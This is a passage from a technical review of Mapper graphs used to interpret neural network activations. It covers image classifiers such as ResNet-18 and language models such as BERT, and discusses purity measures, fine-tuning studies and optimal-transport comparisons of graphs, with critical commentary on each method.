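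With foreground patches, they saw notable class branches at layer 15, which were less clear in the graphs of random patches and of all patches. Background patches also gave clear branches at layers 15 and 16. They inferred that the background probably plays an important part in separating the classes, which is plausible for ships on water or aeroplanes in the sky. However, each vector this deep in the network draws on a large part of a 32 × 32 picture, so a vector from a "background" patch can still contain information about the animal or vehicle beside it.

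In their 2023 survey, Ballester and colleagues doubted the claim that these patches bring out branches at earlier layers, writing that it "is not evident from the experiments". Purvine and colleagues had judged the branches by eye, so there is no measurement to settle a disagreement about how much the graphs differ.

The pattern at the last layer also appears in other networks. Purvine and colleagues ran 13,000 larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes through pretrained ResNet-18, InceptionV1, InceptionV3 and AlexNet. These networks have between 6.6 million and 61.1 million parameters. All four produced graphs with similar branches, for both random and foreground patches. But the graphs covered only the last layer, so the evidence that the branches fade toward earlier layers still comes from ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

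### Measuring purity

To put a number on the mixing, Purvine and colleagues defined three purity scores. The purity of a node $i$ depends only on $c_i$, the number of different class labels in it:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{c_i}$$

A point $x$ can belong to more than one node because the slices overlap. Its purity is the average over the $n_x$ nodes that contain it, and the purity of a class $k$ is the average over the $N_k$ points in that class:

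$$\beta_x = \frac{1}{n_x}\sum_{i \ni x} \alpha_i \qquad\qquad \gamma_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{x \in k} \beta_x$$

Suppose a graph has three nodes. Node P contains deer 1 and deer 2, node Q contains deer 2, deer 3 and horse 1, and node R contains horse 1 and horse 2. P and R each have one label and score 1, while Q has two labels and scores 1/2. Deer 1 is only in P, so it scores 1. Deer 2 is in P and Q, so it scores their average, 3/4. Deer 3 is only in Q, so it scores 1/2. The purity of the deer class is the average of these three scores, 0.75. The horses score 3/4 and 1, so their class purity is 0.875.

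On ResNet-18, both node purity and class purity generally rose with depth, which agrees with the visual impression. The choice of patches made less difference. Node purity was slightly higher with the top five foreground patches and somewhat lower with random patches. Class purity stayed below 0.6 for all ten classes, even at the last layer, which seems low for a graph whose branches look nearly pure.

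Part of the explanation may be that the node score does not depend on how many points carry each label. A node with 99 deer and 1 horse has two labels and scores 1/2, the same as a node with 50 of each, so a single stray picture halves the score of an otherwise pure node. Large nodes are more likely to contain strays, so a finer cover, which makes the nodes smaller, will tend to raise the score even if the network has not changed. Comparing the purity of two layers is safe only if their nodes are of similar size.

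Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Visualizing and Analyzing the Topology of Neuron Activations in Deep Adversarial Training*, used a better score, which Ballester and colleagues give as

$$1 - \frac{H(D_i)}{H(D)}$$

Here $D_i$ is the distribution of labels in node $i$, $D$ is the uniform distribution over all classes, and $H$ is Shannon entropy, which measures how unpredictable a label drawn from a distribution is. The score is 1 for a node with a single class and 0 for an even mix of all classes.

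| Contents of the node (ten classes in the data) | Score from the number of labels | Score from entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 deer | 1 | 1 |
| 99 deer, 1 horse | 0.5 | about 0.98 |
| 50 deer, 50 horses | 0.5 | about 0.70 |
| 10 pictures from each class | 0.1 | 0 |

Entropy distinguishes the two middle cases, but an even mix of horses and deer still scores 0.70, which may make it seem purer than it is. The same mix would score 0 if the data had only two classes, so scores are not directly comparable between datasets with different numbers of classes.

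### Noise and adversarial attacks

Purvine and colleagues next added random noise to every pixel of the 50,000 pictures and rebuilt the graphs of the last layer. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, the branches hardly changed. As the noise increased, the classes merged, as one would expect from a network losing accuracy. At a standard deviation of 0.3, the graph built from the top five foreground patches still had good branches, while the graphs from all patches and from the single top foreground patch were less clear.

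They used the same DBSCAN radius as for the clean images so that the graphs would be comparable. But noise can change the lengths of the vectors and the distances between them, so a radius that suits the clean cloud may be too large or too small for the noisy one. The fixed radius may have caused some of the loss of branches.

An adversarial attack also changes the pixels, but an attacker chooses the changes to cause errors. Adversarial training defends against this by including altered pictures in the training data. Zhou and colleagues built Mapper graphs of activations from networks trained this way. According to Ballester and colleagues, the networks were a simple fully connected network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Stronger attacks made the samples harder to tell apart in the activation space, and accuracy fell.

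This agrees with the noise experiment, but a link between mixed activations and lower accuracy is almost inevitable at a late layer, because the network computes its answer from those activations. A way to find individual pictures that are vulnerable to attack would be more useful. Zhou and colleagues report that their tool provides one and say it may help make networks more robust.

### Using the network's predictions as lenses

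In *Topological structure of complex predictions*, Liu, Dey and Gleich (2022) used the probability that the network assigns to each class as a lens, so a classifier with ten classes provides ten lenses. Unlike vector length, these probabilities are directly connected to the network's answer.

Ordinary Mapper can handle several lenses by dividing each lens's range into intervals and putting the points into the resulting boxes. But ten lenses with ten intervals each give ten billion boxes, nearly all of them empty. Liu and colleagues found that this approach mostly produced tiny, disconnected fragments, so they developed a method that divides only the regions that contain data.

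The method starts by linking each picture to its nearest neighbours in the activation space. It then smooths the predictions over these links. If $P$ is the table of predictions, with one row per picture and one column per class, each smoothing step computes

$$P^{(t+1)} = (1-\alpha)P + \alpha D^{-1}A\,P^{(t)}$$

where $A$ records which pictures are linked and $D$ how many links each one has. With $\alpha = 0.5$, every picture's new values are half its original prediction and half the current average of its neighbours.

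Next, the program finds the class whose smoothed values vary most across the pictures, and cuts the range of those values into two slightly overlapping halves. Within each half, pictures connected by neighbour links form a group. The program repeats the procedure on each group, choosing the most variable class again each time, until the groups are small enough. It then merges very small groups into their neighbours and turns each remaining group into a node, with edges between nodes that share pictures. Finally, it adds edges to connect isolated fragments, so, unlike in an ordinary Mapper graph, an edge does not always mean that two nodes share pictures.

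Liu and colleagues tested the method on 12,894 training photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, using ResNet-50, a deeper version of ResNet-18. In the part of the graph for petrol pumps, they found seven photographs labeled "cassette player" that showed cars. They guessed that the photographs came from advertisements for cars with cassette players. Other parts of the graph separated church interiors from exteriors, and single golf balls from piles of them and from people playing golf.

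They then tested the mislabelled cars more rigorously than most Mapper findings are tested. They retrained the classifier 100 times and checked whether the seven photographs still lay close together in the graph, next to pictures from another class. All seven did in 74 of the runs, and at least four did in every run. None of 10,000 random groups of seven photographs met the same conditions. On average, the network misclassified only 1.3 of the seven, so someone reading through a list of its errors would have missed most of them.

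This is good evidence that the group is not an accident of one training run, but each run retrained only the last layer, which turns activations into class probabilities. The activations, and therefore the neighbour links, should have been nearly the same every time, so the check does not show what would happen with a network trained from scratch.

For comparison, they ran ordinary Mapper on the same activations, with the network's raw class scores as lenses, ten intervals per lens and DBSCAN for clustering. The graph had ten large pieces, one for each class, and did not reveal the mislabelled cars. About 28% of the photographs were in tiny fragments or counted as noise. They describe only one such graph for these photographs, and other settings might have done better.

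Liu and colleagues applied the method at a much larger scale, comparing AlexNet with ResNet-50 on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. They used the predictions of both networks as 2,000 lenses, and the computation took 7.24 hours. Both networks did well on some groups of screwdriver photographs, but AlexNet generally failed unless the handle and the tip were both clearly visible, while ResNet-50 also recognised partial views and screwdrivers against busier backgrounds. A similar graph compared ResNet-50 with VOLO, a newer network that uses attention, a mechanism for weighing parts of the image against one another. When a photograph labelled "hook" also contained a chain, ResNet-50 often predicted "chain".

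Such graphs work well for finding label errors and groups of pictures on which one network outperforms another. They are less useful for showing that activations separate by class, because the lenses already contain the network's class prediction. If the lens is vector length instead, any separation has to come from the activations themselves.

### Newer networks and other methods

Most of the image classifiers in these studies are convolutional networks with designs from 2012 to 2016. Later, *Comparing Mapper Graphs of Artificial Neuron Activations* (Zhou, Jenne and colleagues, 2023) examined the differences between graphs. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) applies Mapper to vectors that each represent a human concept in the activation space, rather than to the activations of individual inputs. It compares two ways of computing these vectors and finds that vectors based on the boundary between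 concepts have a distinct structure with fewer intervals.

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Researchers seem to have rarely or never applied Mapper to them so far, although nothing in the algorithm prevents it. Each layer produces one vector per patch, usually plus one for the whole picture, so a researcher would again have to decide which vectors to include.

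*Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) examines a masked autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing images with most patches missing. It tracks the summary vector, the patch vectors and the average of the patch vectors through 12 layers, and uses t-SNE to show class structure emerging. The paper notes that t-SNE does not describe geometrically how the classes are arranged from layer to layer. Mapper could partly fill that gap, though its graphs, like t-SNE plots, would depend on the settings.

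Other researchers look for individual features instead of the shape of the activation cloud. *SALVE* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a larger set. This method found features specific to single classes in both ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. In the transformer, heat maps for two of these features highlighted the church building and the springer spaniel in the example photographs. Such features can be measured in any new picture, whereas a branch of a Mapper graph describes only pictures used to build the graph.

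## Mapper graphs of language models

With text, researchers no longer have to choose between patches and whole inputs, because every token has its own vector. The labels are also more reliable than those of image patches, because a label such as "preposition" describes the token itself. But there are no synthetic pictures to help with interpretation, so researchers have to read the sentences that a node's tokens come from to work out what the tokens have in common.

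BERT's vectors depend on context, so a word that occurs 500 times in a collection of texts contributes 500 different points, which Mapper may put in one node or spread over many. If the points for "in" from "in March" and "in Paris" end up on different branches, the vectors must carry information about the surrounding words. A fork between two different words is weaker evidence of this, because different words already have different vectors before the first layer processes any context. BERT starts from a fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary and adjusts it for position in the sentence.

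### Pronouns, adjectives and prepositions in BERT

Rathore and colleagues took their 81,857 tokens, about 11,000 of them punctuation marks, from the Georgetown University Multilayer (GUM) corpus, a collection of annotated English texts. They built graphs for all 12 layers of a BERT model that had not been fine-tuned. Most of the graphs they describe use 80 intervals with 30% overlap, and the lens is again vector length.

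At layer 3, a node of general adjectives splits into a branch about size ("bigger", "largest", "highest") and a branch about goodness ("better", "best"). At layer 12, a chain of nodes contains both "me" and "my" until "me" splits off into its own branch. These forks separate different words, so they could partly reflect spelling. But the "my" branch also contains one "me", from a speaker who was riding "on me bike", where "me" is dialect for "my". Spelling cannot explain that placement, which suggests, though from only one token, that the layer groups these words by grammatical role.

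The layer 9 graphs separate different uses of the same word. One branch of prepositions contains uses of "in" that refer to time, and another contains uses that refer to place. Among the tokens related to water, some nodes are about the sea and one is about cooking and connects to olive oil, though other nodes mix rain, cooking and the sea. A chain runs from museums and artworks to exhibitions, then forks into paintings and photographs. Rathore and colleagues also found a branch that separates uses of "after" and "when", but had trouble describing the difference.

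The only test of these readings was the judgement of one person, Vivek Srikumar, a specialist in machine learning for language at the University of Utah. He explored the graphs with the team and found several of the patterns surprising. He also belongs to a project that classifies prepositions by meaning, including time versus place, so he was well placed to recognise the split in "in" but also more likely than most people to look for it. Rathore and colleagues mention that other clusters looked noisy, but they don't say how many forks had no clear linguistic meaning.

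They also compare layers, and conclude that early layers group words by part of speech and basic meaning, while later ones reflect more of the sentence. Earlier research with other methods had found the same. But they used the angle between vectors for the layer 3 graph and ordinary distance for the layer 9 graphs, so some of the contrast between the layers may come from that change.

### Following a model through fine-tuning

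In *TopoBERT*, Rathore, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used Mapper to follow fine-tuning, which is the further training of an existing model on labelled examples of one task. Their main task was to assign each preposition in a text a semantic role, such as "Time" or "Topic". They saved the model after every five updates of its weights and built a graph for each layer from the training examples, with 50 intervals and 50% overlap.

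Before fine-tuning, the graphs of layers 9 and 12 each consisted of one large chain of mostly mixed nodes and some isolated nodes. After 176 updates, they had broken up into separate chains, most of which contained a single role. Much of this change had happened by update 70. The graph of layer 1 looked about the same throughout. Consistent with the graphs, the entropy-based purity score moved towards 1 in layers 9 and 12 and hardly changed in layer 1.

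In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues also concluded, without using Mapper, that fine-tuning mainly affects BERT's top layers. They trained small classifiers on the vectors, measured how similar the vectors were before and after fine-tuning, and disabled layers.

Rathore and colleagues also found that the average purity of the nodes at layer 9 was correlated with accuracy on examples held out from training (0.930). This correlation is less impressive than it sounds because both rose quickly and then levelled off during the same training run, and almost any two curves with that shape are highly correlated. A better test would compare many separately trained models and check whether those with purer graphs are more accurate.

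Their attempt to predict individual errors is more informative. For each held-out preposition, they found the most similar training example and looked up the purity of its node. If the purity was above a threshold, they predicted that the model would assign the right role. The model was right about 80% of the time, so always predicting success would be equally accurate. In the cases where the purity rule predicted success, the model was right consistently more often than that, although the rule also predicted failure for some answers that were correct. They did not compare the rule with the model's own probability for its answer, which is available without building a graph.

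Mixed nodes can also suggest why a model confuses certain labels. Partway through fine-tuning, one chain at layer 9 combined the roles "Cost", "Possession" and "Theme", and its sentences were all about money. BERT-Tiny, which has 4.4 million parameters compared with BERT-base's 110 million, still had large mixed chains after fine-tuning. In RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, one chain had the single label "Identity", but "as" came at the front of the sentences at one end of the chain and later in the sentences at the other end. The labels do not mark this difference, so the model had not simply learned it from the labels.

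The researchers interviewed five language-processing specialists after a tutorial on the tool. One suggested using the mixed nodes to choose difficult examples for further training. That would be a good practical test of the graphs, but nobody in the study ran it.

### Explanations written by another model

Yan and colleagues' program, Explainable Mapper, uses the language model GPT-4o to interpret the nodes. Users can ask the model about five kinds of element in the graph.

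| Element | What the user selects | What the explanation covers |
|---|---|---|
| Node | One cluster of tokens | What the tokens and their sentences have in common |
| Edge | Two nodes that share tokens | How usage changes from one node to the next |
| Path | The shortest route between two nodes | How usage changes along the route |
| Component | A separate piece of the graph | What its nodes have in common |
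| Trajectory | One sentence from each of two nodes | How small edits turn one sentence into the other |

Yan and colleagues left loops out because small ones can be artefacts of the method.

To explain a node, GPT-4o receives its tokens with their sentences and writes a short description and three keywords. It then writes five variants of each sentence, typically by replacing one word, but always leaves the token of interest in place. The program runs these variants through BERT and checks whether the token's new vector $y$ is still close to the node's original vectors. If $U$ is the set of $m$ original vectors and $\bar{d}_U$ is the average distance between pairs of them, a variant passes when

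$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{x \in U} d(y, x) < \bar{d}_U$$

The program keeps one passing variant of each sentence, if there is one. GPT-4o then writes a second description, using the same instructions but only the variants. Finally, a small language model called MiniLM converts the two descriptions into vectors $e_1$ and $e_2$, and the consistency score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s = \frac{e_1 \cdot e_2}{\|e_1\| \, \|e_2\|}$$

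Identical descriptions score 1. The same procedure works for edges, paths and components. Trajectories get no score, so users have to judge them by reading the edited sentences.

The test for staying in the node is approximate because it ignores whether the new vector has the right length for the slice and whether DBSCAN would have put it in the cluster. A large node will usually contain some original members that fail the test, because the members' average distances to the others lie on both sides of the threshold.

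### Why a stable explanation may be false

Yan and colleagues state that a high consistency score does not make an explanation correct. The same model writes both descriptions from the same instructions, so its usual mistakes will probably appear in both. The variants also keep the token and most of its sentence, which favours vague descriptions. For example, "Prepositions that express relations in time" would fit nearly any node of temporal prepositions and should score well on all of them, without explaining why they are separate nodes.

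It is also hard to know what counts as a high score. One of the six experts who tried the system asked for a reference point, because 0.83 means little unless we know how similar MiniLM would rate descriptions of two unrelated nodes. Another expert said he would not read an explanation with a very low score. That seems sensible, since an explanation that changes with every small edit is unlikely to help much, but it would be a mistake to accept an explanation because its score is high.

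A correct explanation should predict which sentences belong in the node and which do not. One way to test it is to look for sentences that match the explanation but fall outside the node. The scoring procedure removes this evidence by discarding variants that leave the node.

Trajectories between sentences can test an explanation of the graph's structure. In the last layer of a fine-tuned BERT, the word "until" appeared in two disconnected pieces of the graph. GPT-4o suggested that the pieces differed in their use of precise times. Yan and colleagues chose a sentence from each piece and had GPT-4o write 13 intermediate sentences that gradually turned one into the other. The token moved to the other piece between the eighth and ninth sentences. But the ninth and tenth sentences still contained precise times, so the explanation was wrong. The position of "until" had changed, from early in the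 first eight sentences to near the end in the rest.

Position is a better explanation, but the evidence for it is a single trajectory in which other words also changed. Repeating the test with several dozen pairs of sentences that differ only in the position of "until" would settle the question with fairly little effort.

### Recovering what was already known

The first version of the study, in 2025, checked whether the system could reproduce earlier findings about BERT. Most of the examples came from a model that Yan and colleagues had fine-tuned on 4,282 prepositions with 41 role labels. One example was the word "since", which can refer to time ("since Monday") or to a cause ("since it was raining"). The two uses were mixed at layer 1, lay towards opposite ends of a path at layer 6, and by layer 12 had separated into three pieces that matched the role labels. The word "as" split into two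 pieces at layer 5, one for comparisons such as "twice as much" and one for roles such as "as a nurse".

They also ran the original BERT, without fine-tuning, on a second collection of texts. At layer 1, one piece of the graph contained words about finding or releasing information, such as "noticed" and "published". Nodes whose words all had the same part of speech were most common in the middle layers. Both findings fit earlier research, which had found that the early layers represent similarities in word meaning and the middle layers represent grammar.

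The results for "since" and "as" are the most convincing, because different uses of one word moved apart. The evidence from possessive pronouns is weaker. At layer 4 they formed one piece with a separate branch for each pronoun, and Yan and colleagues took this as confirmation that the middle layers combine grammatical function with context. The shared piece suggests a common function, but "my" and "her" would also have separate branches if the vectors recorded only which word was present.

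In all these examples, the researchers knew what they expected to find and judged the match by eye. The replications are a useful check that the graphs can display real structure, but they give little indication of how often an unexpected pattern would be real. One possible example of such a pattern is a path of nodes for the word "to", whose labels change from "Goal" to "Organization". GPT-4o's explanation, with a score of 0.86, was that the sentences narrow to educational settings. Yan and colleagues suggest that BERT has trouble telling the two labels apart in such sentences. Counting BERT's errors on sentences about schools and universities would test this directly, but they do not report doing so.

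The 2026 version compares BERT with ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type with 22 layers. Yan and colleagues used 27,504 tokens from the CIA World Factbook, a reference work on countries, after removing very common words. In the graph of BERT's last layer, "economy" and "GDP" belonged to a medium-sized piece about countries' finances. In the graph of ModernBERT's last layer, they belonged to one large piece that also contained "tourism" and "agriculture". The researchers suggest that ModernBERT may connect more subjects, while BERT keeps finer distinctions.

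The settings could account for some of this difference. For each layer, Yan and colleagues set the DBSCAN radius to the median distance from a token to its fifth-nearest neighbour, so about half of the tokens have fewer than five neighbours within the radius, even before Mapper separates some neighbours into different slices. Many tokens may drop out of the graph as outliers, and a slightly larger radius could greatly change the number of separate pieces. In ModernBERT's last layer, "World" as part of a name became an outlier. They read this as a sign of more dispersed, context-dependent vectors, but the word might rejoin the graph at another setting.

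### Models larger than BERT

BERT and ModernBERT are encoder models, which process a whole text at once and do not generate replies. The other models Yan and colleagues examined (BERT-Tiny, RoBERTa and DeBERTa) are encoders too, and the comparisons in TopoAlign also concern BERT. GPT and Llama models are decoder-only, so they generate text one token at a time and compute each token's vector from that token and those before it. There seems to be little Mapper work on the activations of decoder-only models, although most of the specialists interviewed for TopoBERT asked for it in 2023. The topological studies of language models' hidden states that *Topological Attribution Distance (TAD)* (2026) reviews mainly use persistent homology.

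Yan and colleagues leave decoder-only models to future work because the method of altering sentences would need to change. In a decoder-only model, the vector for the token of interest stays the same if GPT-4o replaces a word that comes after it. The altered sentence could still pass the distance test and contribute to a high consistency score, even though it provides no evidence about the node.

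Vector length may also be a poor lens for these models. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) plotted GPT-2 and Llama activations with PCA and UMAP and found that the vector at the first position in a text is unusually long. A few very long vectors stretch the range of the lens. If they were 50 times as long as the others, a cover of 50 equal intervals would put nearly all the remaining tokens into the first one or two intervals. Leaving out the first token or using an adaptive cover should avoid this.

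Another proposal is to apply Mapper to the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from the activations. The post *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that raw activations of large language models reveal little, and applies a variant of Mapper to features from GPT-2-small. One chain in its graph runs from phrases like "attributed to" through "connect" and "link" to "in conjunction with", which the post interprets as increasingly explicit relationships. This is a loose reading of one hand-picked example. The post also serves as a product demonstration, since its graphs were made with Cobalt, software from the company BluelightAI. A follow-up comment describes a more promising find, a large group of features that respond to the previous token. A language model had written explanations for these features, and most were wrong. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025)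 also study relationships between such features in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, and warn that UMAP can place unrelated features side by side.

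## Comparing Mapper graphs across layers, training stages and models

Several of the findings so far come from comparing two Mapper graphs by eye. For example, Purvine and colleagues judged that class branches fade toward the earlier layers of ResNet-18. But each layer has its own graph, and the drawings do not show which nodes in different graphs correspond. A claim such as "this branch splits two layers later" requires a rule for matching nodes between graphs.

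### Matching nodes by shared inputs

Researchers can base this rule on the inputs. If they run the same pictures through the network and build a graph at each layer, they can treat every node as a list of pictures and compare the lists. The positions of the points would not work, because layers often have different numbers of neurons, which leaves no distance defined between their vectors.

Suppose an earlier layer has two nodes, E1 with pictures 1 to 4 and E2 with pictures 5 and 6. A later layer has three nodes: L1 with pictures 1 and 2, L2 with pictures 3 and 4, and L3 with pictures 5 and 6. E1 and L1 share two pictures and contain four distinct pictures between them. Their Jaccard index, which TopoAct also uses to set edge thickness, is therefore 2/4 = 0.5.

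| Pair of nodes | Pictures in both | Pictures in only one | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 and L1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| E1 and L2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| E1 and L3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| E2 and L1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| E2 and L2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| E2 and L3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The overlaps show that E1 split into L1 and L2, while E2 continued as L3. Real graphs are messier because nodes overlap within a layer, a large node may share a few inputs with dozens of others, and DBSCAN may discard an input at one layer but not at the next. Researchers therefore need a method that weighs all the overlaps together.

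### An optimal-transport distance

In *Comparing Mapper Graphs of Artificial Neuron Activations*, Zhou and colleagues used optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one arrangement to another at the lowest total cost. The material here is weight. The nodes of each graph share a total weight of 1, and nodes with more members generally get more of it. A transport plan $\xi$ specifies how much weight $\xi(y, y')$ moves from each node $y$ of one graph to each node $y'$ of the other. The distance $d$ comes from the cheapest plan:

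$$d^2 = \min_{\xi} \sum_{y,\,y'} \text{cost}(y, y')\,\xi(y, y') \qquad\qquad \text{cost}(y, y') = \sum_{x} \left(\omega(x, y) - \omega'(x, y')\right)^2$$

The function $\omega(x, y)$ describes how input $x$ relates to node $y$. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the node contains the input and 0 otherwise. The cost of moving weight between two nodes is then the number of inputs that belong to only one of them, as in the third column of the table.

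In the example, E1 has four of the six pictures, so its weight is two thirds, and each of the other nodes has a weight of one third. The optimal plan sends half of E1's weight to L1 and half to L2, and all of E2's weight to L3. Its objective value is 2/3 + 2/3 + 0 = 4/3, which gives a distance of about 1.15. The plan is as useful as the distance because it shows which nodes of the later graph correspond to which nodes of the earlier one.

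The paper prints the cost as a sum over all pairs of inputs, one from each graph, instead of over the shared inputs. With the simplest $\omega$, that sum would depend only on how many inputs each node contains. This is probably a mistake, because the version above follows from the paper's general formula when every input is matched to itself.

The general formula also covers graphs built from different inputs. It needs a second plan, $\pi$, to match the inputs:

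$$d_{GW}^2 = \min_{\pi,\,\xi} \sum_{x,\,x',\,y,\,y'} \left(\omega(x, y) - \omega'(x', y')\right)^2 \pi(x, x')\,\xi(y, y')$$

*Hypergraph Co-Optimal Transport* (Chowdhury, Needham and colleagues, 2021) provides the theory behind this method. A hypergraph is a graph whose edges can join any number of points, so a Mapper node can be treated as an edge that joins all its members. Finding both transport plans at once is harder, and the search can end at a solution that is good but not the best. In a small test, Zhou and colleagues started the search from 20 random positions. The best solution had a value of 0.1079 and the next best 0.1372, and the two matched some nodes differently because the graph was nearly symmetrical.

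An approximate comparison may still be better than the alternatives, because many distances between Reeb graphs, the continuous shapes that Mapper graphs approximate, are impractical to compute. Even for Reeb graphs without loops, approximating one standard distance to within a factor of three is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general.

### What the distance found in ResNet-18

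Zhou and colleagues used the distance to study how activations change with depth. They built graphs of ResNet-18 activations with the same images and cover as Purvine and colleagues, and set the DBSCAN radius for each layer by the elbow rule. They measured the distance from the graphs of layers 4, 8, 12, 13, 14 and 15 to the graph of layer 16. They expected the distance to shrink with depth because deeper layers separate the classes better.

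With the simplest $\omega$, the distance generally shrank for both random and foreground patches. But it rose sharply at layer 14 with two other versions of $\omega$ that Zhou and colleagues tried. Both measure how far an input is from a node along the edges of the graph. The value is 0 for an input inside the node. For any other input, it is the length of the shortest path to the node from a node that contains the input. The length of an edge is one minus the Jaccard index of its two nodes in one version, and one divided by the number of inputs they share in the other.

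They wrote that the rise deserves further study, but argued for the simplest version because, in their view, whether two nodes overlap matters more than how much. The argument is reasonable, but they made it after seeing which version agreed with their hypothesis. The simplest version also uses less of the graph's structure. In the example, moving E1's weight to L1 and L2 counts the same whether those nodes lie on one branch or on two. The simplest version therefore measures how much the inputs have been regrouped, while the path-based versions, which disagree with the hypothesis, come closer to measuring a change in the branches.

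The experiment also lacks a baseline for the distance between two graphs of the same layer. Such graphs would also differ if they were built from different random patches or with slightly different settings, so without a baseline it is hard to judge how large the differences between layers are. Random patches also add some noise to the comparison between layers, because the patches drawn from the same picture at two layers may show different parts of it.

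The transport plan gave a more direct result. Zhou and colleagues coloured the pure nodes of the layer 15 graph by class, then passed those colours to the matching layer 16 nodes in the plan. Many layer 16 nodes received the colour of their own class, and two whole branches matched their counterparts. Claims that a branch persists from one layer to the next need this kind of evidence, although Zhou and colleagues judged the agreement by eye and gave no count.

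They also tested the distance on two well-known 3D scans, an armadillo and a rabbit. They simplified the graph of each scan in three steps, from 506 nodes to 147, 54 and 23 for the armadillo and from 423 to 114, 44 and 22 for the rabbit. As expected, the distance from the most detailed graph rose with each step.

### Matched regions in TopoAlign

A single distance does not show what changed between two graphs, and a transport plan for hundreds of nodes is hard to read. TopoAlign, a program by Yan and colleagues, looks for larger regions that correspond. It builds both graphs with the same settings and combines them into a joint graph. The joint graph keeps all the original edges and adds an edge between any two nodes from different graphs if they share at least one input.

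To arrange the drawings, the program connects each pair of linked nodes from different graphs with a spring whose strength is their Jaccard index, so that matching nodes end up in similar places when the two graphs appear side by side. Users can turn this effect up or down. At zero, the program lays out each graph independently, so corresponding regions may appear anywhere.

TopoAlign then divides the joint graph into regions by spectral clustering, a method that finds groups of nodes with many edges inside the group and few leading out of it. If $W$ is the table of edge weights and $D$ the diagonal matrix of each node's total weight, the program computes

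$$L = I - D^{-1/2}\,W D^{-1/2}$$

and finds the first $k$ eigenvectors of $L$. These give each node $k$ coordinates, and nodes with many connections between them tend to get similar coordinates. A standard clustering method, k-means, then groups the nodes by these coordinates. The program chooses $k$ by an elbow rule, and each group that contains nodes from both graphs is a matched pair of regions.

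By default, this step gives every edge a weight of 1 and does not use the Jaccard index. A pair of nodes that share one word out of several hundred therefore counts as much as a pair with identical members. TopoAlign does report the Jaccard index of each pair of regions afterwards, so users can spot poor matches.

Each region may consist of several disconnected pieces. The program follows the shared inputs between these pieces and assigns one of five patterns.

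| Pattern | What happens between the two graphs | Possible interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | One piece corresponds to one piece | Both group these inputs in the same way |
| Fan-out | One piece corresponds to several | The group has separated |
| Fan-in | Several pieces correspond to one | The groups have merged |
| Crossing | Several pieces correspond to several, with partial overlaps | The inputs have been regrouped |
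| Vanishing or appearance | A piece has no counterpart | Only one graph has this group |

In the earlier example, E1 would be a fan-out and E2 a one-to-one match if no other nodes connected L1 to L2. A vanishing piece needs more careful interpretation, because its inputs are still in the data and may only have become outliers or spread over many small nodes.

The regions also depend on the edge weights. In one comparison, the default weights cut a single piece of the first graph into seven regions. When Yan and colleagues increased the weights of the edges within that graph, the seven regions merged into one. They present the regions as a starting point for exploration, not as a unique best solution, so the number of matches should not be used to measure how similar two models are.

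### BERT during fine-tuning

Yan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-Tiny to assign one of 57 roles to each of 4,872 annotated words, mostly prepositions. They used the same lens and cover as in TopoBERT and saved the models after each of six epochs (full passes through the training data).

The last layer of BERT-base had 78 matched pairs of regions between epoch 2 and epoch 6. One group at epoch 2 contained uses of "like" with two different roles, "Theme" ("it seems like it's healthier") and "Manner" ("I felt like I was in heaven"). The model labeled 64.5% of the words in this group correctly. By epoch 6, the two roles had separated completely and accuracy was 100%.

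Possessives with the role "Whole", such as "my" in "my hair", formed one piece with 100% accuracy at both epochs. The piece for "since", "as" and "after" merged with the piece for "for", which Yan and colleagues interpret as the model grouping words with the same role. In a crossing pattern, three time-related roles that had partly mixed at epoch 2 were in separate pieces by epoch 6. The program also identified individual words that had been grouped with the wrong role, such as a "StartTime" word among "Time" words. An engineer could check whether those words are ambiguous or mislabelled.

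All 4,872 words came from the training data, however, so the model had already been trained on their correct labels. Perfect accuracy on a group at epoch 6 may mean that the model learned the distinction between the roles or that it memorised the examples. The same problem affects the suggestion that splitting within a single role is a sign of overfitting. The role "Identity" split into one piece for "as" and two for "of", all with 100% accuracy. Accuracy on new sentences would help show whether the extra split did any harm.

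Yan and colleagues caution that a model can still predict correctly in a region where roles are mixed, although mixing often goes with lower accuracy. Their example seems to be the "like" group, where nearly two thirds of the answers were right despite the mixed roles. This example is weak, because a model can reach that figure by always choosing the more common of two roles. But the general point is sound, because groups that share a node may still be separable, as with the horses and deer in ResNet-18.

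### Comparing layers and model sizes

In the fine-tuned BERT-base, each piece of the graph at layer 3 contained uses of the same word, whatever their role. At layer 7, most pieces contained a single role, but many roles were spread over several pieces, apparently because the layer made finer distinctions than the labels do. By layer 12, pieces with the same role had largely merged, even when they contained different words. Four groups at layer 3, each containing uses of one word, became three groups based on role at layer 12, and the crossing pattern between them made the change easy to follow.

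The order of these changes broadly agrees with earlier research on BERT's layers. Layer 12's organisation by role is less surprising, because the model computes its answer from that layer and fine-tuning trained it to predict roles correctly. The merging between layers 7 and 12 may also be partly due to the DBSCAN radius, which differs between the layers. Rebuilding both graphs with several radii would show how much the radius affects the merging.

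BERT-Tiny has only two layers of 128 neurons, and its final graph remained more mixed than BERT-base's, as in TopoBERT. The worst matched region contained uses of "like" with three different roles. BERT-base separated them and had 100% accuracy, while BERT-Tiny mixed them and had 58%. Both models had 100% accuracy on a region with the role "Theme", which in BERT-Tiny contained only the word "for". A cluster for "with" in the same role appeared only in BERT-base.

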